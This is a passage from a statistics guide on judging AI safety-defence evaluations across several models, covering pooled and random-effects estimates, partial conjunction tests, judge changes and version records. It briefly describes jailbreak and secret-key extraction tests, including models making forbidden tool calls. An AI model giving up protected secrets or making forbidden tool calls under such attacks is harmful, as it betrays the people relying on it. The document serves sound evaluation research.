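| It works on average over these four | Average with the models fixed | Supported: −7.0 points (−10.2 to −3.8) |
| It works on average over models like these | Random-effects interval | Not supported: −7.0 points (−21.1 to +7.1) |

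The table uses standard errors clustered by request. It also treats the errors of the four estimates as independent, which is doubtful because every model received the same 100 requests.

### At least one model, or at least two

Only A passed Holm's correction earlier, so the team can claim an effect on at least one model, and it can name that model.

To claim an effect on at least two models, the team has to reject a different null hypothesis from the usual one in a meta-analysis, which combines several studies of one question. The usual null hypothesis is that none of the studies has an effect. One strong study can be enough to reject it, as Wang and Owen (2015) point out in *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing*, so model A could do so alone, however little the defence does on the other models. *JUMP*, a paper on genomic experiments, uses the null hypothesis that at least one study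 has no effect, so rejecting it takes evidence from every study.

Benjamini and Heller (2008), in *Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses*, developed a test that also covers the claims in between. Their *partial conjunction* null hypothesis is that fewer than u of the m effects are real. The method, as Bogomolov (2021) describes it in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, ignores the u − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest. The simplest way to combine them is Bonferroni's correction:

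p = (m − u + 1) × (the u-th smallest p-value)

Suppose the defence works only on A, so A's p-value can be arbitrarily small. The team wrongly claims that the defence works on a second model only if at least one of the other three has a p-value of at most 0.05/3. As with the ordinary Bonferroni correction, the chance of that is at most 5% however strongly the tests depend on each other, so the shared requests do not invalidate the test.

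| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of four | 4 × 0.000001 | 0.000004 |
| At least two | 3 × 0.115 | 0.34 |
| At least three | 2 × 0.49 | 0.98 |
| All four | 1 × 0.72 | 0.72 |

The claim about all four models has a smaller p-value than the weaker claim about three only because Bonferroni's multiplier is conservative. With the same standard error, B's effect would have to be about 7.6 points instead of 5 for the team to claim an effect in two models. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the remaining p-values, does no better here, with a p-value of 0.38. It also requires independent p-values, and those from models tested on the same requests may not be independent.

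The team should choose u in advance, as the usual framework in *Combining Partial True Discovery Guarantee Procedures* requires. Otherwise it can test "at least one", "at least two" and so on in order, and stop at the first failure. This gives a lower bound on the number of real effects, as Heller (2012) discusses in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*. The bound needs no further correction, because it is too high only if the team passes the test for one more model than the true number, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In the running example, the bound is one.

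Two-sided p-values can be small for an effect in either direction, so "at least two" could include a model on which the defence helps the attacker. One-sided p-values avoid this. B's one-sided p-value is 0.057, which makes the p-value for at least two models 0.17, still well short of significance.

*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) applied the same test to language software to check whether one algorithm beats another on at least u of N datasets. To use the test, a safeguard team only has to count models instead of datasets.

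### The average over the tested models

If the team cares only about these four models, their average effect is −7.0 points and its standard error is

√(4.10² + 3.17² + 2.89² + 2.79²) / 4 = 1.64 points.

Because the models are fixed, the uncertainty comes only from the choice of requests and run-to-run variation. If the shared requests gave the four estimates a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would rise to 2.57 and the interval would run from −12.0 to −2.0, still excluding zero.

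The claim is therefore sound, but it describes none of the four models well. Model A contributes 5 of the 7 points in the average. Without model A, the average is −2.7 points, with an interval of −6.0 to +0.7.

The average also depends on how the team weights the models. Weighting each estimate by its precision (one divided by its squared standard error), as meta-analysts often do, gives an average of −5.1 points (−8.1 to −2.0). A then gets only 15% of the weight because it has the largest standard error. Precision weighting therefore counts A least because the defence changes the outcome on more prompts there, which is also what makes A interesting.

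Weighting by use makes more sense for a company that runs several models. If A handles 70% of its traffic and the others 10% each, the average effect is −14.8 points (−20.5 to −9.1). If A handles 5% and the others share the rest equally, the average effect is −3.5 points (−6.7 to −0.3). The team should fix the weights before it sees which model benefits. If it has no particular deployment in mind, equal weights are the easiest to defend.

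### Models nobody has tested

Papers often go further and make claims about language models in general. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed 72 security papers on language models and judged that 34 extended findings, at least in part, to models they had not tested. Only five of the 34 discussed the problem.

They also showed that two versions of a model with the same name can behave very differently. They made 1,000 attempts per model to extract a secret key that the model was instructed to protect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% and 16.11% of attempts. A claim about "untested models" can therefore include another version of a model that the team tested.

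A *random-effects* analysis treats the four models as a sample from a population of models. Its interval for the population's average effect comes from the spread of the four estimates:

1. The standard deviation of −20, −5, −2 and −1 is 8.8 points.
2. Dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 4.4 points.
3. With only four models, the multiplier comes from the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is 3.18 instead of 1.96.
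4. The interval is −7.0 ± 14.1, or −21.1 to +7.1 points.

Using 1.96 would have given −15.7 to +1.7, which is too narrow because four values give a poor estimate of the spread. (With equal weights, this calculation is the same as the Hartung-Knapp correction, which meta-analysts use when they have few studies.)

More requests would hardly help. The mixed-model section estimates that the true effects have a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that estimate is right, even an unlimited number of requests would narrow the interval only to about −20 to +6. Testing more models would help much more. With the same average and spread, nine models would be enough to exclude zero.

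A larger effect on A would widen the interval. If the defence had lowered A's rate by 40 points instead of 20, the average would be −12, but the interval would run from −42 to +18. This is because an effect of 40 points on one model and almost nothing on the other three makes it harder to predict how the defence would affect a fifth.

The interval is for the average effect across the population of models, and the effect on any single new model is even harder to predict. If the effects are normally distributed, an approximate 95% range for the next model runs from −37 to +23 points.

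Even these intervals are calculated as if the team had drawn its models at random, which no team does. Researchers pick models that are popular, cheap or open, so the results provide little evidence about a model they would never have picked, such as one a company has trained for its own use.

### Testing whether the models differ

A significant result on one model and a non-significant result on another are not enough to conclude that a defence works better on the first, though this is a common mistake. In the first table of the running example, which treated prompts as independent, the defence's effect was significant on B (p = 0.006) and not on C (p = 0.23). But the two effects differ by 3 points, with a standard error of √(1.83² + 1.67²) = 2.48, so the p-value for the difference is also 0.23. Those data give no good reason to think that the defence works better on B.

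The right test compares the two effects directly. A's effect is 15 points larger than B's, and clustered standard errors give an interval from 4.8 to 25.2 and a p-value of 0.004. Multiplying the p-value by six, for the six possible pairs of models, gives 0.02, so the team can say that the defence works better on A than on B.

*Cochran's Q* tests all the models together. It divides each estimate's distance from the precision-weighted average by that estimate's standard error, squares the results and adds them up. If the true effect were the same on all four models, Q would average 3, one less than the number of models. Here it is about 16.5 (p = 0.0009), and model A contributes 13.3 of that. I² estimates the share of the variation between estimates that goes beyond sampling error, which here is (16.5 − 3)/16.5, or 82%.

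Without A, Q falls to 0.9 on 2 degrees of freedom (p = 0.63). This does not show that the other three effects are equal, because the interval for the difference between B and D runs from −12.3 to +4.3 points. The team also cannot say that the defence works *only* on A. That claim would require equivalence tests on the other three models, and none of those models passes with the registered margin of 5 points.

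The size of a difference between models also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. With the defence, A's attack success rate fell from 40% to 20%, a ratio of 0.50. On B, the attack succeeded only without the defence on 11% of prompts and only with it on 6%. If no prompt had a successful attack both with and without the defence, B's rate fell from 11% to 6%, a ratio of 0.55. The defence's effect would then differ between the two models by 15 points but hardly at all in relative terms. The team should check whether A simply had more successful attacks to stop before looking for something special about A.

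### One significant model out of six

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models that could call software tools, for example to query patient records. Each model faced 42 jailbreak scenarios several times under different system prompts. The main outcome was the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call.

Cartagena and Teixeira wrote each scenario in two ways, one naming the tool and the other stating only the goal. Under the neutral system prompt, naming the tool lowered GPT-5.2's share of safe runs by 10 percentage points (p = 0.018), while the other five models had p-values above 0.10. They applied Bonferroni's correction to 18 planned comparisons of system prompts but not to this comparison, because they treated breakdowns by wording as exploratory.

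Multiplying 0.018 by six gives 0.11, so the data do not support the claim that naming the tool matters on even one model. The true figure is probably higher because, as Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge, their test treats repeated runs of a scenario as independent, which makes its standard errors too small. They accurately write that "only" GPT-5.2 shows a significant effect, but a reader could easily take this to mean that GPT-5.2 differs from the other five models. Showing that would require a test of the differences. The effect also varied within GPT-5.2. Naming the tool increased forbidden calls by 21 to 29 points in three fields, including finance, but reduced them by 19 points in human resources.

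The planned comparisons make a useful contrast. The table gives the percentage of safe runs under each system prompt.

| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions added | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

The safety instructions are a simple safeguard, and they raised the share of safe runs on every model, by 15 to 42 points. All six results pass the correction for 18 comparisons. The average gain is 28 points, and a random-effects interval calculated from the rounded figures runs from about 16 to 40. Here the data support all four claims, including the one about similar models, because no single model carries the result. (What the gain means is another matter. Much of it came from models that called no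 tools at all. Claude did so in 74% of neutral runs and 93% of runs with the safety instructions.)

When the system prompt encouraged tool use, the share of safe runs fell by 5 to 15 points for five of the six models but rose by 29 points for DeepSeek. The average change is −8.6 points without DeepSeek and −2.3 with it, so the six-model average understates the drop in the other five. Cartagena and Teixeira traced DeepSeek's rise mainly to its making fewer tool calls of any kind, though they could not explain why it did.

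The direction of an effect also matters in a partial conjunction test. The largest of the six p-values in these results is 0.017, so taken at face value the test supports a change on all six models, but one of those changes is in the opposite direction to the others.

### Leaving out one model at a time

A common check on a pooled result is to repeat the analysis, leaving out one model at a time. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) provides a good example. It studies tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. One test changes a number partway through a calculation and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. Some researchers use only the problems that the model originally solved, and Pan and Pan measured how much this choice inflates the score.

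| Model | Problems | Inflation (points) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | +1.6 | −3.4 to +6.6 | 0.540 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 200 | +2.4 | −2.6 to +7.2 | 0.337 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | +7.4 | +4.3 to +10.4 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 300 | +6.0 | +0.2 to +11.8 | 0.046 |

Pan and Pan specified one pooled test in advance. It gave an odds ratio of 1.70 between solving a problem and passing the test, an association 5.19 standard errors from zero. The association remained significant whichever model they left out, but without GLM-5.3 it was only 2.24 standard errors from zero (p = 0.025).

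The published figures are enough to test all four claims. The inflation is clearly real on at least one model. The equal-weight average inflation is +4.3 points (+1.9 to +6.7). The random-effects interval (−0.1 to +8.7) includes zero, so the claim about similar models narrowly fails. For inflation on at least two models, the partial conjunction test with Bonferroni's correction gives p = 3 × 0.046 = 0.14.

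The leave-one-out results give another way to test that last claim. Suppose only one model had any inflation. Without that model, the other three would have none, and a valid pooled test on them would be significant at most 5% of the time. So if every leave-one-out test is significant, we can claim that the effect is present on at least two models. The largest leave-one-out p-value is a partial conjunction p-value, here 0.025. Pooling does better than Bonferroni's correction because small effects in the same direction add up, but it needs independent data from each model. In the running example, the average without A has a p-value of 0.12, so neither method supports claiming an effect on a second model.

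Leaving out models can't show which other model has the effect, or that a typical model has it. The change in a p-value is a poor measure of a model's influence, because removing a model also removes its data. GLM-5.3 accounted for 1,000 of the 1,600 problems. Even with the same effect, cutting the sample to 600 problems would have lowered the pooled result from 5.19 standard errors to about 3.2. The rest of the drop, to 2.24, reflects a weaker association in the other three models, whose pooled odds ratio is about 1.47.

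The study's design partly determined how much weight each model received. GLM-5.3 had the largest inflation in pilot runs of 100 problems, at 8.8 points, and ended up being tested on ten times as many problems as GLM-5.2. The average inflation is 6.1 points when models are weighted by number of problems, and 4.3 points when they are weighted equally. Testing more where an effect looks promising is a sensible way to confirm it, but it gives the most promising model more weight in a pooled result.

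Pan and Pan also report an I² of 0%, which is weak evidence that the models agree. GLM-5.2's own odds ratio is 1.36, with an interval from about 0.5 to 3.6. The p-value of 0.025 is not far below the significance threshold. Pan and Pan counted missing or unreadable answers as failures, and when they excluded those answers, the inflation shrank on all four models.

A team should not discard a model because of leave-one-out results. In the running example, nothing is wrong with A's data. The average over B, C and D estimates a different quantity, and a team that drops A after seeing its result has chosen that quantity to suit the result. The team should report the averages with and without A side by side.

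### Why related models are not separate confirmations

Leaving out one model is a weak check if a closely related model stays in. Models from one developer often share training data and safety training, and many open models are modified copies of the same base model. If a defence exploits a quirk of the base model, it may work on every modified copy of it but on no other models.

Geneticists have a similar problem. *Extracting replicable associations across multiple studies* (2016) recounts an argument that biases in a study population can look much like the effect of a common gene variant, so the result would reappear if someone repeated the study on the same population. The remedy is to repeat it on a similar but not identical population. For a safeguard, that means testing on models from different developers, preferably with new requests and a second judge, since an error in a shared judge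 can also reappear on every model.

If the true effects on four models have a correlation of 0.5, the four models provide as much information about the population average as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 unrelated models. Testing all four on the same requests makes this worse. The spread between the estimates does not reflect errors they share, so the random-effects interval is too narrow.

One remedy is to leave out whole families of models. Pan and Pan's four models come from two developers, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. From the published counts, the two DeepSeek models alone give a pooled odds ratio of 1.49 and a p-value of 0.03, so the result does not depend on Zhipu's models. But two developers are far too few to support a claim about developers in general.

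The evidence in the running example would look much weaker if B, C and D were versions of the same model. The team would then have tested two families, with average effects of −20 and −2.7 points. A random-effects interval from these two values extends 110 points to either side of their average, making the interval wider than the range of possible effects.

### What one model's result is worth to its users

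For a company that uses only model A, only the result on that model matters. The defence's estimated effect there is −20 points, with an interval of −28.0 to −12.0, or −30.2 to −9.8 if the company picked A because the defence worked best on it. Either way, the reduction is large and well supported for the kind of request tested, and the four-model average of −7.0 points would badly understate it.

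A company that uses model C should ignore that average for the opposite reason. Its best estimate is −2 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a useful reduction to a small increase. Gringras's scaffolding study had the same pattern. Map-reduce lowered DeepSeek V3.2's safety by about 15 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most about 2, so the average loss of 7.3 points was a poor guide for users of either model.

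The result on A should still be tested again, because the largest of four estimates tends to be too large. Rerunning A alone on 100 new requests would take a quarter of the resources of the original experiment. The team could also try to explain why A is different. If it suspects that the defence helps models with weak safety training, it can choose a fifth model with weak safety training from another developer, register the prediction and test it. A reduction on that model would support a claim about a second model and give a reason to expect the defence to work on similar ones, which further analysis of the original four models could not do.

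## Whether evidence carries over when the test itself changes

A repeat test of model A adds to the earlier evidence only if it measures the same thing. By the time the team runs it, the provider may have updated the model used as the judge, someone may have published a stronger attack, or the developer may have released a new version of A. Some statisticians would keep accumulating evidence across such changes, because discarding good data is wasteful. The opposite view is that a new judge, attacker or model version defines a new estimand, so the team has to start accumulating evidence again from zero.

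### Carrying evidence forward or starting again

The best example of accumulating evidence comes from medicine. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) describes more than ten similar trials of whether BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine, protects health workers against COVID-19. The researchers pooled the trials while the trials were still running. By the end of 2020, two unfinished trials were enough to conclude that the vaccine had no clinically relevant benefit. The pooled intervals are wider than usual, extending about three standard errors to either side instead of two, but they stay valid however many trials and updates follow.

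This approach also copes with *accumulation bias*, a term from *Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis* (2019) for what happens when early results decide whether anyone runs a later study. Suppose the team tests a useless defence on 100 requests, with model B's standard error of 3.17 points, and collects a second batch only if the first shows a significant reduction. When that happens, the first batch shows an average reduction of 7.4 points, so the two batches together show one of 3.7 points. Nobody has hidden any data. The wider intervals keep the chance that any of them ever misses the true effect at 5%, whatever made the team continue, but the pooled estimate is still too large. (If the team fixes the set of tests in advance, whatever the results, ter Schure and colleagues regard the extra width as a needless cost.)

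However, the vaccine trials all addressed the same question. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) recommend e-values for research programmes in which earlier outcomes decide whether a later study runs. But their plan for such a programme starts by fixing the null hypothesis, the population, and an outcome that matches the estimand.

A combined betting balance can mislead when the null hypothesis isn't fixed. Suppose the team's balance reaches 50 under one attack, and new bets under a stronger attack multiply it by 0.9. The resulting balance of 45 is well above the threshold of 20. It is valid evidence against the hypothesis that the defence helps against *neither* attack, but all of that evidence came from the first attack. Only the factor of 0.9 measures the evidence about the stronger attack.

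So the restart view is right about claims, but the team can still use old results to choose the stake for the new bets, the number of requests and the smallest effect worth looking for. These choices don't make a bet unfair if the team makes them before the new data arrive.

### Which revisions keep the estimand

The runs with and without the defence are called the two *arms* of the test, as in a medical trial.

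| Revision | Same estimand? | Old data | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| More requests from the same source | Yes | Pool with the new data | Nothing; run both arms on the new requests |
| Requests from a different source | No | Report separately | Both arms, on the new requests |
| New judge, same definition of harm | Yes, but measured differently | Re-score the saved answers in both arms | Human checks of the judge, and any attack that the old judge guided |
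| New definition of harm | No | Re-score as a new outcome | As for a new judge |
| New attack | No | Still valid for the old attack | Both arms |
| New model version | No | Still valid for the old version | Both arms |
| Revised defence | No | Reuse the undefended arm if the model is unchanged | The defended arm |
| Corrected analysis | Yes | Reuse all sound data | The calculations |

Increasing the number of attempts per request also changes the estimand, but the team can keep its old answers if attempts are independent. It would need only 40 more attempts per request to go from 10 to 50.

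**Model versions.** Many published results can't be placed in this table because readers can't tell which model they describe. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 security papers and found that 53 gave too little detail to identify the model precisely, and another 9 partly had the same problem. None of these 62 papers discussed the problem. The missing details matter even when the model's name and size are known. Evertz and colleagues attacked two versions of CodeLlama 7B, an open model for writing code, that different distributors had compressed to 4 bits. The attack success rate was 15.49% for one version and 58.16% for the other.

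Both arms must therefore use the same model version. If a team ran the undefended arm on the safer of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo versions described earlier and the defended arm on the other, it would conclude that a defence with no effect had raised the success rate by 11.5 points.

A judge built on a language model can also give different results when the underlying model changes. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published detector of hateful posts and ran it on three versions of GPT-4. One version caught 82% of the posts and another caught 41%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* therefore used the same underlying model for all five of its judges that need one. Nguyen and colleagues used StrongREJECT's written instructions with a different model from the original, and they note that the original accuracy checks don't establish their version's accuracy.

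Re-scoring saved answers takes little effort, but the team has to rerun any attack that uses a judge while it runs. In Nguyen and colleagues' version of PAIR, a language model judged each attempt and could end the search early. A different judge might have let the search continue, leading to answers that the original run never produced. The team should also save every answer, because if it keeps only the one the old judge rated highest, it can't tell which one the new judge would have picked.

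A defence's result against one attack is weak evidence of how it will perform against another. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study let through 3% of attacks from one family and 19% from another. Published defences have often lost much of their measured effect once attackers adapted to them. The old estimate still applies to the attacks it was measured on, but most readers want to know how well the defence works against current ones.

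**Corrected analyses.** METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, publishes estimates of each model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model is predicted to succeed half of the time. It estimates this by fitting a curve of success against task length. Until March 2026, its software mistakenly penalised steep curves, so the fitted curves were slightly too shallow. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), the mistake raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

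No model had to repeat a task, and the estimand stayed the same, but the error did not cancel in comparisons between models. An analysis bug in a defence test may not cancel between arms either, so the team has to recompute all the results.

METR also tried other reasonable analyses. Fitting different curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR rightly reported these results as alternatives and kept its main method. Unlike fixing a mistake, which restores the intended analysis, switching from one reasonable analysis to another after seeing the results gives the team another chance to get the number it wants.

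### Re-scoring after the result is known

A new judge offers the same extra chance, and re-scoring is tempting because it takes so little work. Suppose a team's registered test of a useless defence finds no significant reduction, and the team then re-scores the saved answers with a second judge. If the estimates from the two judges have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one shows a significant reduction is about 4.5%, instead of the planned 2.5%. Adding more judges raises it further. The team registered a single judge to prevent this, and the error rate is still higher than planned even if they call the second judge an improvement.

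The damage is easier to see in a betting test. In the earlier example, 15 helps and 5 harms left the team with a balance of 12.1, short of the 20 it needed. If a second judge rates one of the harms as a help, the balance becomes 1.4¹⁶ × 0.6⁴ = 28.2, which is enough to pass. But each bet was fair because the team placed it before knowing the outcome, and a team that picks the judge afterwards is choosing between outcomes it has already seen.

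If the team computes one final balance per judge and reports the larger, the expected value of that figure under the null hypothesis can be as high as 2 instead of 1, so the threshold would have to rise from 20 to 40. A team that is unsure which judge to trust can instead split its starting money between two judges in advance and add up the final balances. The threshold then stays at 20, and passing it supports the claim that the defence works according to at least one of the judges.

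Sometimes a team has to change the judge, for instance when a provider retires the model it uses. The team can then re-score all the answers and report the new result next to the old one, whatever the outcome. If the team has already seen the old result, it is safest to treat the re-scored effect as exploratory and collect new answers for any confirmatory claim.

### Separating a change in the test from a change in the defence

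Re-scoring is appropriate in a *bridging study*, where the team scores the same answers from both arms with the old and new tests to measure how much changing the test affects the result.

Suppose the team replaces its judge and then revises the defence. These are invented results for model A:

| Answers | Judge | Without defence | With defence | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original defence | Old | 40% | 20% | −20 |
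| Original defence, same answers | New | 30% | 16% | −14 |
| Revised defence | New | 30% | 12% | −18 |

The revised defence accounts for a change of −4 points, which is an improvement, and the new judge for a change of +6. Without the middle row, which separates these two changes, the revision would appear to have made the defence slightly worse.

Each change needs its own confidence interval. Both judges scored the same answers, so the first change is a paired comparison. If the new judge alters the paired score in one direction on 8% of prompts and in the other on 2%, the clustered standard error is 2.4 points and the interval for the change runs from +1.3 to +10.7. Treating the two effects as if they came from separate samples would more than double the standard error, to about 5.6.

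To measure the effect of the second change, the team compares the defended arms on the same prompts. If only the revised defence stops the attack on 9% of all prompts, and only the original stops it on 5%, the interval for the change in attack success rate runs from −9.6 to +1.6 percentage points. The team therefore has only weak evidence that the revision improved the defence, though it has good evidence that the judge changed the result.

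The undefended model is the same in the last two rows, so the team can reuse its answers. The team should still regenerate a sample of them to check that the provider has not changed the model. If the old judge is still available, the team should also use it to score the revised defence, because the measured improvement may depend on the judge.

METR did something close to this when it changed its tests in January 2026. It enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to different software for running them. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives results for three models under all four combinations:

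| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

In figures that predate the March correction, the new software lowered the horizon of o3, an OpenAI model, by 16 minutes on the old tasks but raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. The effect of changing the software can therefore depend on which tasks are used, and a study that tests only the old software on the old tasks and the new software on the new tasks can't show how much of the total difference came from each change.

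The intervals around these time horizons are too wide to show much. o3's interval on the old tasks with the new software runs from 39 to 150 minutes. METR learned more by comparing scores task by task, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

For most of the 14 models that METR re-estimated, the new horizon fell within the old interval. As METR points out, this is a weak check because the old intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks, whereas the two sets overlap heavily. By METR's counts, 102 tasks were in both sets unchanged. Horizons calculated on those tasks alone would show how much of the difference comes from the added and edited tasks.

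The differences were large for some models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131. METR accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in return for better tasks. Another 19 models have no new estimate, in some cases because they are no longer available, so a bridging study has to be done while the old models can still be run.

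### The next MLCommons judge

The MLCommons benchmark will soon need a bridging study, because Maple and colleagues plan a new judge for version 1.1 and the version 1.0 judge may have distorted some results. In version 1.0, three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests, so the gap between their two rates was negative. A fourth had a gap of only 3.3 points. All four are among the five large systems, whose gaps average close to zero. The three small systems average about 21 points, which is near the 19.8 points in version 0.5, so the choice of systems could explain much of the apparent progress between the two versions.

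Maple and colleagues offer three explanations for the negative gaps. A system may fail to interpret a disguised request, it may detect the disguise and refuse, or the judge may fail to interpret a disguised answer and score it as safe. MLCommons has kept the prompts, answers and scores, so it can help test the third explanation by using a new judge to rescore the version 1.0 answers to both the plain and the attacked requests. If the negative gaps disappear, the old judge was probably responsible. If they remain, MLCommons will need human labels or new runs to distinguish between the first two explanations.

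The published error rates can't replace this work, because correcting the version 1.0 results with them would give negative rates of harm, which are useless for a comparison with version 1.1. When Maple and colleagues checked the judge against human labels, it flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, every system would have a measured unsafe rate of at least 37.9%. But the measured averages were below 19%, both for plain requests and under attack. The 859 labelled answers, which came from attacks on only 15 requests, must therefore be unlike most answers in the benchmark.

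Version 1.1 will also take its requests from a private set and cover more attacks. Re-scoring old answers can't isolate the effects of those changes. To isolate them, MLCommons would also have to run some of the 264 old requests and the old attacks on the version 1.1 systems.

### What to record at each revision

A reader can follow these changes only if the team keeps a version record. For each revision, it should give what changed, why, who had seen which results when they made the decision, and every earlier estimate. For model A it might read:

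| Version | What changed | Why | Who had seen results | Effect on A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First registered test | | Nobody | −20 |
| 1.1 | New judge | Too many false positives in a human check | The whole team | −14 on the same answers; −20 before |
| 1.2 | Revised defence | Planned update | The whole team | −18; original defence −14 (new judge), −20 (old judge) |

Teams are more likely to leave out the column on who had seen results than any other. Readers can use it to judge whether a revision could have been a response to a disappointing number. Sokolova and Sokolov likewise recommend that clinical trial records state what information was available at each look and which changes the plan allowed in response.

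The record should identify models by their exact files or dated versions, because the same model can appear under different names. MLCommons had a rule against testing any model that had helped to write the attacks, but it tested one that was listed under a slightly different name and noticed only afterward. It kept the results, disclosed the overlap and calculated that removing the affected attack would not change the system's grade. In version 1.1, it will check for overlap by comparing the underlying models instead of their names.

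METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated with each new measurement, is one example of a public record. It provides a dated list of updates, both the old and the new set of horizons, and the data and code. The record is incomplete, since the list covers the March correction in one line without figures and omits the January switch to the new tasks. Even so, few evaluators publish as much. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from early 2026, describes consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge".

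### What "certified" can mean

Some of the methods in earlier sections produce a certificate, such as a betting balance above 20, for a narrow claim. In the running example, the claim would be that the defence lowers the success rate of this attack, at one attempt per request, on requests like these, for this version of model A, according to this judge. If the model, judge or attacker later changes, the certificate still holds for the original test but doesn't extend to the new one.

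In machine learning, "certified" can also mean that someone has proved that no change to an input within a stated limit can alter a system's decision. Such a proof covers every attack within the limit, including ones nobody has thought of. A statistical certificate covers only attacks like those in the test, and more data won't change that, because nobody can sample attacks that don't yet exist.

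The MLCommons grades are statistical in this sense. The top grade, "Excellent", requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%. A system that gave no unsafe answer to any of the 264 plain requests could still have a true rate as high as about 1.1% on similar requests, by the usual 95% bound. Under attack, the grade covers known techniques in a single message but not attackers who adapt over a conversation, so a buyer can't rely on "Excellent" as a promise about every attacker.
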